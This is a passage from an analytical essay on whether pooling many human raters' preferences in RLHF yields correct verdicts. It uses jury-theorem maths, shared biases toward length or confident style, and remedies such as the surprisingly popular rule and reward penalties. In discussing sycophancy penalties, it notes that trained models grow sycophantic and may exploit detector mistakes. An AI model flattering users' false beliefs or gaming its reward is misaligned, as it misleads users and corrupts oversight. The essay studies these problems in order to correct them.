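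Hélène Landemore's reply, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), is that a larger and more inclusive group contains more ways of thinking about a problem. Drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, she argues that people who think differently tend to make different mistakes, which offset each other. Part of this case rests on an identity about averages. If *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ, and their estimates $x_i$ have the average $\bar{x}$, then

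$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. The spread cannot be negative, so the group's error is never larger than its members' average error, whatever biases they share.

Majority voting offers no such guarantee. Pooling can make an estimate more accurate while making the wrong choice more likely. Suppose raters estimate how many more correct statements summary A contains than summary B. The true difference is 1, but their estimates are normally distributed around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The average squared error is 6.25 for a single rater and about 2.25 for the mean estimate of a very large group. Yet about 40 percent of individual raters would correctly choose A, while the majority of a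 very large group would almost always choose B.

### Do different biases cancel?

Opposite biases do cancel. If half the raters like long responses and the other half dislike them equally strongly, a long wrong response gains no overall advantage from its length. The raters who can detect the truth then decide the verdict.

But biases can differ without being opposed. Suppose a third of the raters like length, a third like a confident tone and a third like lists. As in the earlier example, each rater has a pull of *t* = 1 towards the truth and a pull of *b* = 1.5 towards the favoured feature. If the correct response has none of these features, average competence is 61 percent when the wrong response has one of them, 49.5 percent when it has two and 38 percent when it has all three. Diverse tastes therefore protect this panel when the wrong response appeals to only one of them, but hardly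 at all when it appeals to several.

Training tends to produce responses of the second sort, because a reward model scores responses higher for every feature that raters like. The effect on comparisons is harder to predict. Two responses from the same trained model may both be long, confident and full of lists, and then a taste for these features gives raters no reason to prefer either one.

The voting sites discussed earlier give little reason to expect that tastes for length cancel out. Their estimated preferences for length were positive on average, even after opposing tastes offset each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise calls negative correlation, where one person's error makes another's less likely, a rare possibility.

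### Being right on most items

Raters' measured accuracy is usually well above one half, so a defender of pooling can accept that some items are misleading and still recommend it. In the first mixture described earlier, where a fifth of the items were misleading, one rater was right on 59 percent of items and a very large panel on 80 percent. A developer who can't tell which items are misleading has good reason to prefer the panel.

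Such a developer can also reasonably treat each individual verdict as 80 percent likely to be right, until they notice something about the item that predicts the panel's mistakes. Suppose the panel chose the longer response on 50 of 100 items, and all 20 of its mistakes were among them. A verdict for a longer response is then right only 60 percent of the time, while a verdict for a shorter one is always right. The overall figure still supports pooling, but it is no longer the right level of confidence for either kind of verdict.

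Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes may do more harm than others. Suppose a mistake on a misleading item does *c* times as much harm as one on an ordinary item. In the first mixture, a single rater makes 28 errors on ordinary items and 13 on misleading ones per hundred items, for a total harm of 28 + 13*c*. A very large panel makes 20 errors, all on misleading items, for a total harm of 20*c*. Pooling does less harm as long as *c* is below 4.

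In RLHF, *c* is plausibly above 1. The single rater's mistakes on ordinary items are noise, and a reward model trained on many similar items largely averages them out. The mistakes on misleading items favour the same features, so the reward model can learn them as a pattern. Nobody has measured whether these mistakes do four times as much harm as the ordinary ones.

But asking one rater per item doesn't avoid pooling, because the reward model pools ratings across items. In the planets example, a reward model trained on single ratings still prefers Mercury-style responses, though much less strongly than one trained on majority verdicts. So the objection is partly misdirected when applied to the number of raters per item, because a developer who learns from these raters' choices on these items will train the model in the wrong direction, however few raters see each one.

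### Reversing the majority

A developer who knew that most raters were wrong on an item could take the minority's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that, for independent votes on two options, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight that rises with competence, the probability that the voter is right, and is negative when competence is below one half. If both options are equally likely beforehand to be correct, and each voter is equally accurate whichever one is correct, the weight is the log-odds that the voter is right. A rater with a competence of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41, and one with a competence of 0.4 gets −0.41, so the second rater's vote for one response counts as a vote for the other.

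These weights have to reflect competence on the item being judged, but developers usually test raters on a mixture of items. In the second mixture from earlier, each rater was right 63 percent of the time overall, which gives each of them a weight of 0.53. On the 60 percent of items where competence was only 0.45, the correct weight was −0.20. Weighting raters by their overall accuracy would therefore leave every wrong majority in place.

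To know that the majority is wrong about a particular item, a developer has to find the answer independently, and then no longer needs the vote. Reversing verdicts one item at a time is therefore pointless, but reversing them for a whole kind of item can be useful. By checking a few hundred items, a developer might discover a visible sign that the majority is usually wrong, and then reverse the verdicts on thousands of unchecked items that have the same sign.

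The sign would have to be fairly precise. Suppose the majority is wrong on 20 of 100 items, and the sign appears on 16 of those and on 8 of the other 80. Reversing the 24 marked verdicts corrects 16 and spoils 8, which raises accuracy from 80 to 88 percent. If the sign instead appears on 16 of the other 80, reversing the marked verdicts spoils as many as it corrects, and accuracy stays at 80 percent. As the previous section noted, researchers haven't yet shown that any sign identifies the items most raters get wrong.

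Even a correct sign might not stay correct. If a developer reversed verdicts for long responses, the reward model could learn to prefer short ones, and language models trained on its scores would start writing short wrong answers. The developer would have to check the sign again after each round of training.

### Would an expert or the developer's staff do better?

On a misleading item, even a randomly chosen rater does better than a large panel. But to match the very large panel in the first mixture across all items, a replacement has to be right on 80 percent of them. An expert who is merely better than the average rater would therefore be a poor replacement, unless the panel's mistakes were much more harmful than the expert's.

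Experts and staff may also have the same bias as the raters. Coyne reports that when OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. If researchers who use such a test are too easily impressed by confident explanations, the test will favour raters with the same weakness, and the researchers will find little to correct when they review the ratings. Their agreement with the raters would then not independently confirm that the ratings are right.

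Political philosophers have a further reason to prefer the many to a few experts. David Estlund accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others but rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone left out could then fairly object to being ruled by those chosen. Much of this reasoning does not apply to factual ratings. A developer can test potential raters on questions with known answers, and crowd workers have no right to a say in what dose of a medicine is safe.

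Coyne says that developers are no better placed than raters to answer such a question, unless they have special expertise. That is a reason for developers not to rely on their own opinion, but it doesn't favour a large crowd over a pharmacist. Coyne also says that developers who want evidence about difficult facts should choose raters for their knowledge and may exclude those who lack it.

### Pooling without a claim to truth

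The objection assumes that developers pool ratings to get correct answers. But in another passage that Peyre quotes, Condorcet says that people first adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, by placing authority where the force was. Coyne's three models of the rater's role, mentioned near the start, show how much of the objection remains when developers have other aims.

If raters extend the developer's judgment, the correct choice is the one the developer would have made. Coyne says that developers who use raters in this way can treat disagreement among them as statistical noise. But it isn't only noise if the raters share a bias that the developer doesn't have. If most of them like long responses more than the developer does, the majority can misjudge what the developer wants, and adding raters makes that error more likely. So the objection still applies, with the developer's judgment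 in place of the truth. The developer can easily correct such errors, though, because Coyne allows developers in this position to overrule any verdict they think is mistaken.

The objection applies in full when raters provide evidence about facts, but mostly disappears when the aim is to measure what a community thinks or prefers. A taste for long responses is then part of what the developer wants to measure, and more raters measure it more precisely. In this case, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. The result can still be wrong if the raters don't represent the community, or if they are asked to guess what other people think and share a false impression of it.

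Finally, raters may have the authority to decide how a model behaves. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. The objection doesn't apply to this defence, because the authority of the group's decision doesn't depend on its being correct. Some defences appeal to both accuracy and authority. Coyne cites Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts deserve respect both because they track the truth and because the jurors are chosen at random. On a misleading item, such a defence can rely only on the second reason.

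Developers cannot simply switch to this defence when the evidence for their raters' competence looks weak. Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Hiring crowd workers through an ordinary labelling company usually meets neither condition. Developers who claim to defer to raters while keeping control may also appear to pass on responsibility that is still theirs. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

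The question also has to be one that authority can settle. Coyne thinks a representative group could decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election, even though the election has a factual winner, because declining to answer is a choice about how the model should behave. He treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter of evidence. A fair vote among representative raters does not protect patients if most raters prefer the wrong dose.

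## What would bring raters back above one half?

In the simple model from earlier, most raters choose the wrong response when their taste for a surface feature, *b*, outweighs their ability to detect the truth, *t*. Developers can try to raise *t* or lower *b*. They can also leave the raters as they are and either pool the votes differently or correct the reward model afterwards.

### Helping raters see the truth

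Jain and colleagues gave raters different kinds of help with the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. Individual raters were right 69.3 percent of the time without help and 73.3 percent when they saw the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, a gain of about 0.2 in log-odds. If every item gained that much, an item with a competence of 45 percent would just reach one half, but one at 38 percent would reach only 43 percent.

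Showing raters more of the fact-checker's work was no better. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts were right on 86 percent of the sentences the AI got right, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. If their overall accuracy had stayed at 69.3 percent, they would have been right on only 44 percent of the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw just the search results and quotations were right on 64 percent of these, slightly more than the 61.5 percent for unaided raters. Seeing a verdict can lead all the raters into the same mistake because they no longer have to reach their own conclusions, as they do with quotations.

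Pooling doesn't remove this new shared bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled each text on a subjective task and the majority decided. GPT-4's labels matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement) when they worked without AI suggestions, and 0.79 when they reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. The task had no correct answers, so the suggestions may not have made the labels worse.

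AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in a response, carry a similar risk. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, a model trained to write such critiques. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In Jain and colleagues' own experiment, raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts were about as accurate as raters without help.

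Seeing an AI make mistakes early on may not make raters more careful either. Beck and colleagues varied how accurate the AI's suggestions were on the first three of ten tasks and found no effect on how people handled the other seven.

Experience with the task looks more promising. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, a gain of 0.46 on the log-odds scale. The researchers attribute this to practice. But raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and averaged 13 in the last, so the extra time per sentence may explain part of the gain. The less accurate raters may also have dropped out. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

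Developers can also pass on expertise through a rubric, a list of what a good response to a particular prompt must contain. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language models compared 100 pairs of responses. They were right 92 percent of the time with rubrics written by people and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. The gap shows how much accuracy depends on the rubric's quality, and every rater who uses a bad rubric makes the same mistakes. Neither person was tested without a rubric, and the human rubrics may reflect the same judgments as the dataset's answer key, so the 92 percent doesn't show how much a rubric helps.

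Tools for checking answers also help AI judges, though not always by much. When Findeis and colleagues let AI judges search the web while comparing long factual answers, the accuracy of a simple judge based on GPT-4o rose from 63 to 81 percent. But a prompt that gave more detailed instructions and told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses raised accuracy to 78 percent without search. Adding search to that prompt gained only two more points. Human raters could also write their own answer first. A rater who has already looked up the length of Jupiter's day is less likely to be misled by an explanation about Mercury.

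### Weakening the appeal of style

The simplest way to reduce *b* is to tell raters to ignore style. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) had raters put correctness first and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two responses were otherwise equally good. Across 1,500 comparisons, the raters' choices matched automatic scores 94.9 percent of the time.

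That figure is weak evidence about the protocol, because the raters could see the reference answer. Sun and colleagues were checking their automatic scoring, not testing whether people can ignore style, and they had no group of raters with ordinary instructions. The crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study did not become significantly more accurate when they scored accuracy separately from other qualities.

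Putting correctness first also fails when raters can't tell which response is correct. The raters in an earlier example, who accept 90 percent of correct responses and 60 percent of wrong ones, see no difference in correctness in 58 percent of comparisons, and under the protocol they can decide these on style. If style always favours the wrong response, their overall competence is only 36 percent. Developers should therefore ask for the verdict on correctness first and record it separately, so that they can discard choices based on style.

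Another approach is to compare only responses of similar length. This removes the effect of a preference for longer responses but doesn't make raters more knowledgeable. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, their reward model had almost nothing left to learn from.

Developers can also keep all the comparisons and adjust for style afterwards, as Chatbot Arena does in its rankings. If model *i* has a score $s_i$ and writes a response of length $\ell_i$, the regression is

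$$\ln\frac{P(i\succ j)}{1-P(i\succ j)}=(s_i-s_j)+\gamma\,(\ell_i-\ell_j)$$

The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their responses were equally long. But the coefficient *γ* captures everything that goes with length, including useful content. Suppose one unit of extra length adds 0.2 to a response's log-odds of winning because raters like length, and another 0.2 because longer responses contain more of what the reader needs. The regression gives a *γ* of 0.4. If a model's responses are one unit longer than a rival's and its raw advantage is 0.5, the adjustment reduces that advantage to 0.1. Adjusting only for the raters' preference for length would reduce it to 0.3.

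An answer key can separate the two. In the earlier example, raters were right 92 percent of the time when the correct response was longer and 38 percent of the time when the wrong one was. The log-odds are 2.5 and −0.5, which in the simple model equal *t* + *b* and *t* − *b*. Half their sum gives *t* = 1, and half their difference gives *b* = 1.5. A developer could measure *b* on a few hundred checked items and subtract it from the log-odds of the votes for the longer response on unchecked ones. If 62 percent of raters choose the longer response, subtracting *b* lowers its log-odds from 0.5 to −1, so the shorter response wins. The correction works only if the taste for length is equally strong on the unchecked items.

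A developer may not even need the answer key. They could have a model rewrite each pair to make the short response long and the long one short, then show the two versions to different raters. Averaging the log-odds for the same content across the two versions cancels the effect of length. The difficulty is rewriting a response without adding errors or removing useful detail.

How much a surface feature sways raters may also depend on their working conditions. In their hypothesis about stressed raters, discussed earlier, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat the recorded preference as an average over raters' states when they vote. A state that affects only a minority of votes could still bring competence below one half. Suppose *t* is 0.3, and raters have no taste for reassuring responses in 70 percent of votes but a taste of *b* = 1.5 in the other 30 percent, when they are under strain. When the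 wrong response is the reassuring one, competence is 57 percent in the first group of votes, 23 percent in the second and 47 percent overall.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to find out whether such shifts happen. They state five predictions, with thresholds for how large an effect must be to count, and plan a pilot study on publicly available models. The pilot would look for a style they suspect strained raters reward, using measures such as how soon and how strongly a response validates the user's feelings.

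Nobody has run the audit or shown that this style can be measured reliably. Even if the pilot found the style, something other than strain could be the cause. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only developers have, and public datasets rarely record what raters had seen before, how long they had worked or whether they had taken breaks. A developer with those records could compare ratings of the same items under different conditions, and change shifts or workloads if the ratings differed.

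### Changing who decides

Developers can also give some items to an AI judge instead of people. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and used the raters' majority verdict for the remaining 280 sentences. This combination was right 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for the raters alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the raters could see search results and quotations. They chose the threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Dividing the work helps because people are more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence is low, but no person checks the sentences where the AI is confidently wrong.

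Another option is to let unsure raters abstain. In the planets example, 20 of 100 raters know the answer, and 70 percent of the other 80 choose Mercury. If more than 30 of those 80 abstain, and those leaning toward Mercury and Jupiter abstain at the same rate, Jupiter wins. But the raters who find the explanation about Mercury convincing may not feel unsure. If only the 24 who guessed Jupiter abstain, Mercury's lead grows from 56–44 to 56–20.

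In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proves a jury theorem for voters who learn from feedback when to abstain. Each voter first does a series of practice tasks and finds out after each one whether they were right. They use the results to estimate the probability that their competence is above one half, and vote on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Someone who starts with no opinion about their own competence and gets three of five practice tasks right would estimate this probability at about 66 percent. They would vote if the threshold were 50 percent but not if it were 75 percent.

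Letting raters abstain after practice tasks can bring average competence back above one half when a group of weak raters has pulled it down. If 40 percent of raters have a competence of 0.7 and the rest have 0.35, the average is 0.49. With enough practice tasks, nearly all the weaker raters abstain, and the average among those who vote approaches 0.7.

But Karge assumes that a voter's competence is the same on every task, which is false when some items are misleading. In the second mixture of items described earlier, a rater who got the expected 63 of 100 practice tasks right would be more than 99 percent sure of being competent, and would vote on the misleading items as well. Karge tested the theorem only in simulations built on the same assumptions.

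Weighting raters by their past accuracy has the same weakness unless the test items are of the same kind as the item being judged. Suppose a developer has ten checked questions with tempting wrong explanations, on which informed raters are right 95 percent of the time and uninformed ones 30 percent. Nearly all the informed raters, but only about 1 percent of the uninformed ones, would get at least seven right. Keeping only raters who reach seven would leave about twenty informed raters and perhaps one other, and Jupiter would win the vote easily. Much smaller differences in competence would take hundreds of questions to detect. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even sophisticated weighting schemes have trouble consistently beating a simple majority vote.

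### The surprisingly popular answer

One pooling rule can overturn a wrong majority without checked items. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for the share of other people they think will give each answer. The rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large, historic city. According to RetailWire, McCoy said in an interview that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, while the group had predicted that 23 percent would. "No" was therefore surprisingly popular, meaning more popular than predicted, although it lost the vote.

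Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a model in which people know how others would vote in two possible worlds, but not which world they are in. In the model, 20 in 21 people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would say yes if it were not. Before consulting their own memory, people think the odds are 7 to 5 that it is the capital. By Bayes's theorem, someone inclined to say yes is then two thirds sure that it is, while someone inclined to say no is five sixths sure that it isn't.

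Each person predicts the vote by averaging over the two worlds. A yes voter expects a share of

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac67$$

or about 86 percent yes votes. The same calculation for a no voter gives 5/7, or about 71 percent. Since two thirds of people vote yes, the average prediction is about 81 percent. The actual share is only 67 percent, so yes does worse than expected and the rule selects no.

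The rule works in this model because every prediction is a mixture of the shares in the two worlds and so lies between them. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states this as a theorem. An answer's actual vote share is at the upper end of the range if the answer is correct and at the lower end if it is wrong. Comparing that share with the average prediction therefore shows which world is real, even if the majority votes the same way in both.

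Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct a second example, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, in which two thirds again vote yes and the yes and no voters are exactly as confident as before, but yes is correct. No rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right.

The rule depends on three main assumptions. More people must choose an answer when it is true than when it is false. Voters must have a reasonable idea of the share who would choose it in each case, and their own opinion must influence their prediction roughly as Bayes's theorem requires. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites psychological research finding that people do treat their own answer as evidence about what others will say.

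Raters can prefer longer responses without violating the first assumption. With *t* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, 92 percent of raters choose the longer response when it is correct and 62 percent when it is wrong. If raters know these shares, they predict that the longer response will get between 62 and 92 percent of the votes. When the longer response is wrong, it gets fewer votes than predicted, so the shorter one wins.

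But raters may not know how much they and others like length. Suppose they believe that votes depend only on which response is correct, so they expect 73 percent to choose the longer response if it is correct and 27 percent if it is wrong. When the longer response is wrong, they then predict, on average, that it will get about 53 percent of the votes. It actually gets 62 percent, which makes it surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it, as the majority did. The rule can therefore correct only a bias that raters expect in others. It also gives no information when *t* is 0, because the votes are then the same whether the longer response is correct or wrong.

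Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, the one study that used crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

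The art study also shows the reversal among experts. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing the price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule compensated by requiring only about 25 percent of the votes to choose a high price.

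None of these tests involved comparing responses from a language model. Raters comparing two responses would need to give only one extra number per pair, but the number of predictions grows quickly when they rank more responses. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that the original method would require a prediction for every possible ranking, or 120 for five responses, and develops a version that uses partial rankings instead. Raters who wanted a particular response to win could also submit a falsely low prediction for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding raters so that honest answers earn the most.

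### Correcting the reward

If raters' votes already favour agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward before training the language model. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic.

As before, *s* is the share of the base model's replies that agree with the user's false belief, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights, $e^{\beta r}$, of agreeing and correcting replies. Training changes the odds of agreement from *s*/(1 − *s*) to

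$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Subtracting a penalty *λ* from the score of every agreeing reply multiplies *m*₁ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The odds return to their starting value when $m_1e^{-\beta\lambda}=m_0$. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, training doesn't increase agreement and no penalty is needed. The result is Theorem 6 in the paper:

$$\lambda^*=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

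In the planets example, with one reply of each kind, the penalty is simply the score difference of 0.24, whatever the strength of optimisation.

The theorem also states that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One part of the divergence depends on how much the share of agreeing replies changes, and the other on how the probabilities change within each kind of reply. An equal penalty on all agreeing replies keeps the second part at zero, and stopping at the base model's share keeps the first as small as the constraint allows.

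The penalty controls how often a model agrees, but not how persuasively. In the earlier example, training at *β* = 1 raised the share of replies containing a persuasive falsehood that raters greatly overrated from 5 to 86 percent. The penalty of 2.35 brings total agreement back to the base model's 50 percent, but the persuasive falsehood still makes up 47 percent of all replies. The penalty also doesn't make the model less sycophantic than the base model.

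To apply the penalty, a developer must recognise both that the user's belief is false and that a reply agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. All three make mistakes, especially when a reply only implies agreement, and the model may learn to exploit those mistakes during training. If the detector in this example missed a tenth of agreeing replies at random, the model would agree 66 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

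Penalising all agreement wouldn't require knowing which beliefs are false, but the model might then contradict users who are right. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a small Llama model to ignore misleading hints. Training only on misleading hints raised accuracy with such hints from 54.4 to 63.3 percent, but lowered accuracy with correct hints from 78.5 to 56.4 percent. Adding correct hints, irrelevant hints and questions without hints to the training gave 63.1 percent accuracy with misleading hints and 80.0 percent with correct ones. On a separate sycophancy test, however, this balanced training hardly changed how often the model followed a user's wrong opinion.

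Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made the replies chosen by best-of-*N* selection less sycophantic. No one has yet measured whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder penalty does.

### Which remedies need an answer key?

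The agreement penalty requires the most outside information, because someone or something must judge whether the user's belief is false on every prompt where the penalty might apply. Sun and colleagues showed raters a reference answer, which requires having one for each item. Once a developer has those answers, raters are mainly useful for judging things other than correctness.

Other remedies need only a sample of checked items. A developer can use the sample to weight raters, give them the feedback that Karge's rule requires, separate a preference for length from a preference for useful content, or decide when to trust an AI judge. The sample must include the kinds of items that mislead raters, or it will support the wrong correction.

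A developer can give raters more time and access to sources, have them compare responses of equal length, and apply the surprisingly popular rule, all without knowing the correct answers. The rater-state audit doesn't require them either, but it could only show that strained and rested raters choose differently, not which group is right more often. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell whether any of these changes has brought competence above one half. A rise from 0.40 to 0.45 would make each rater more accurate but leave a very large panel almost always wrong.
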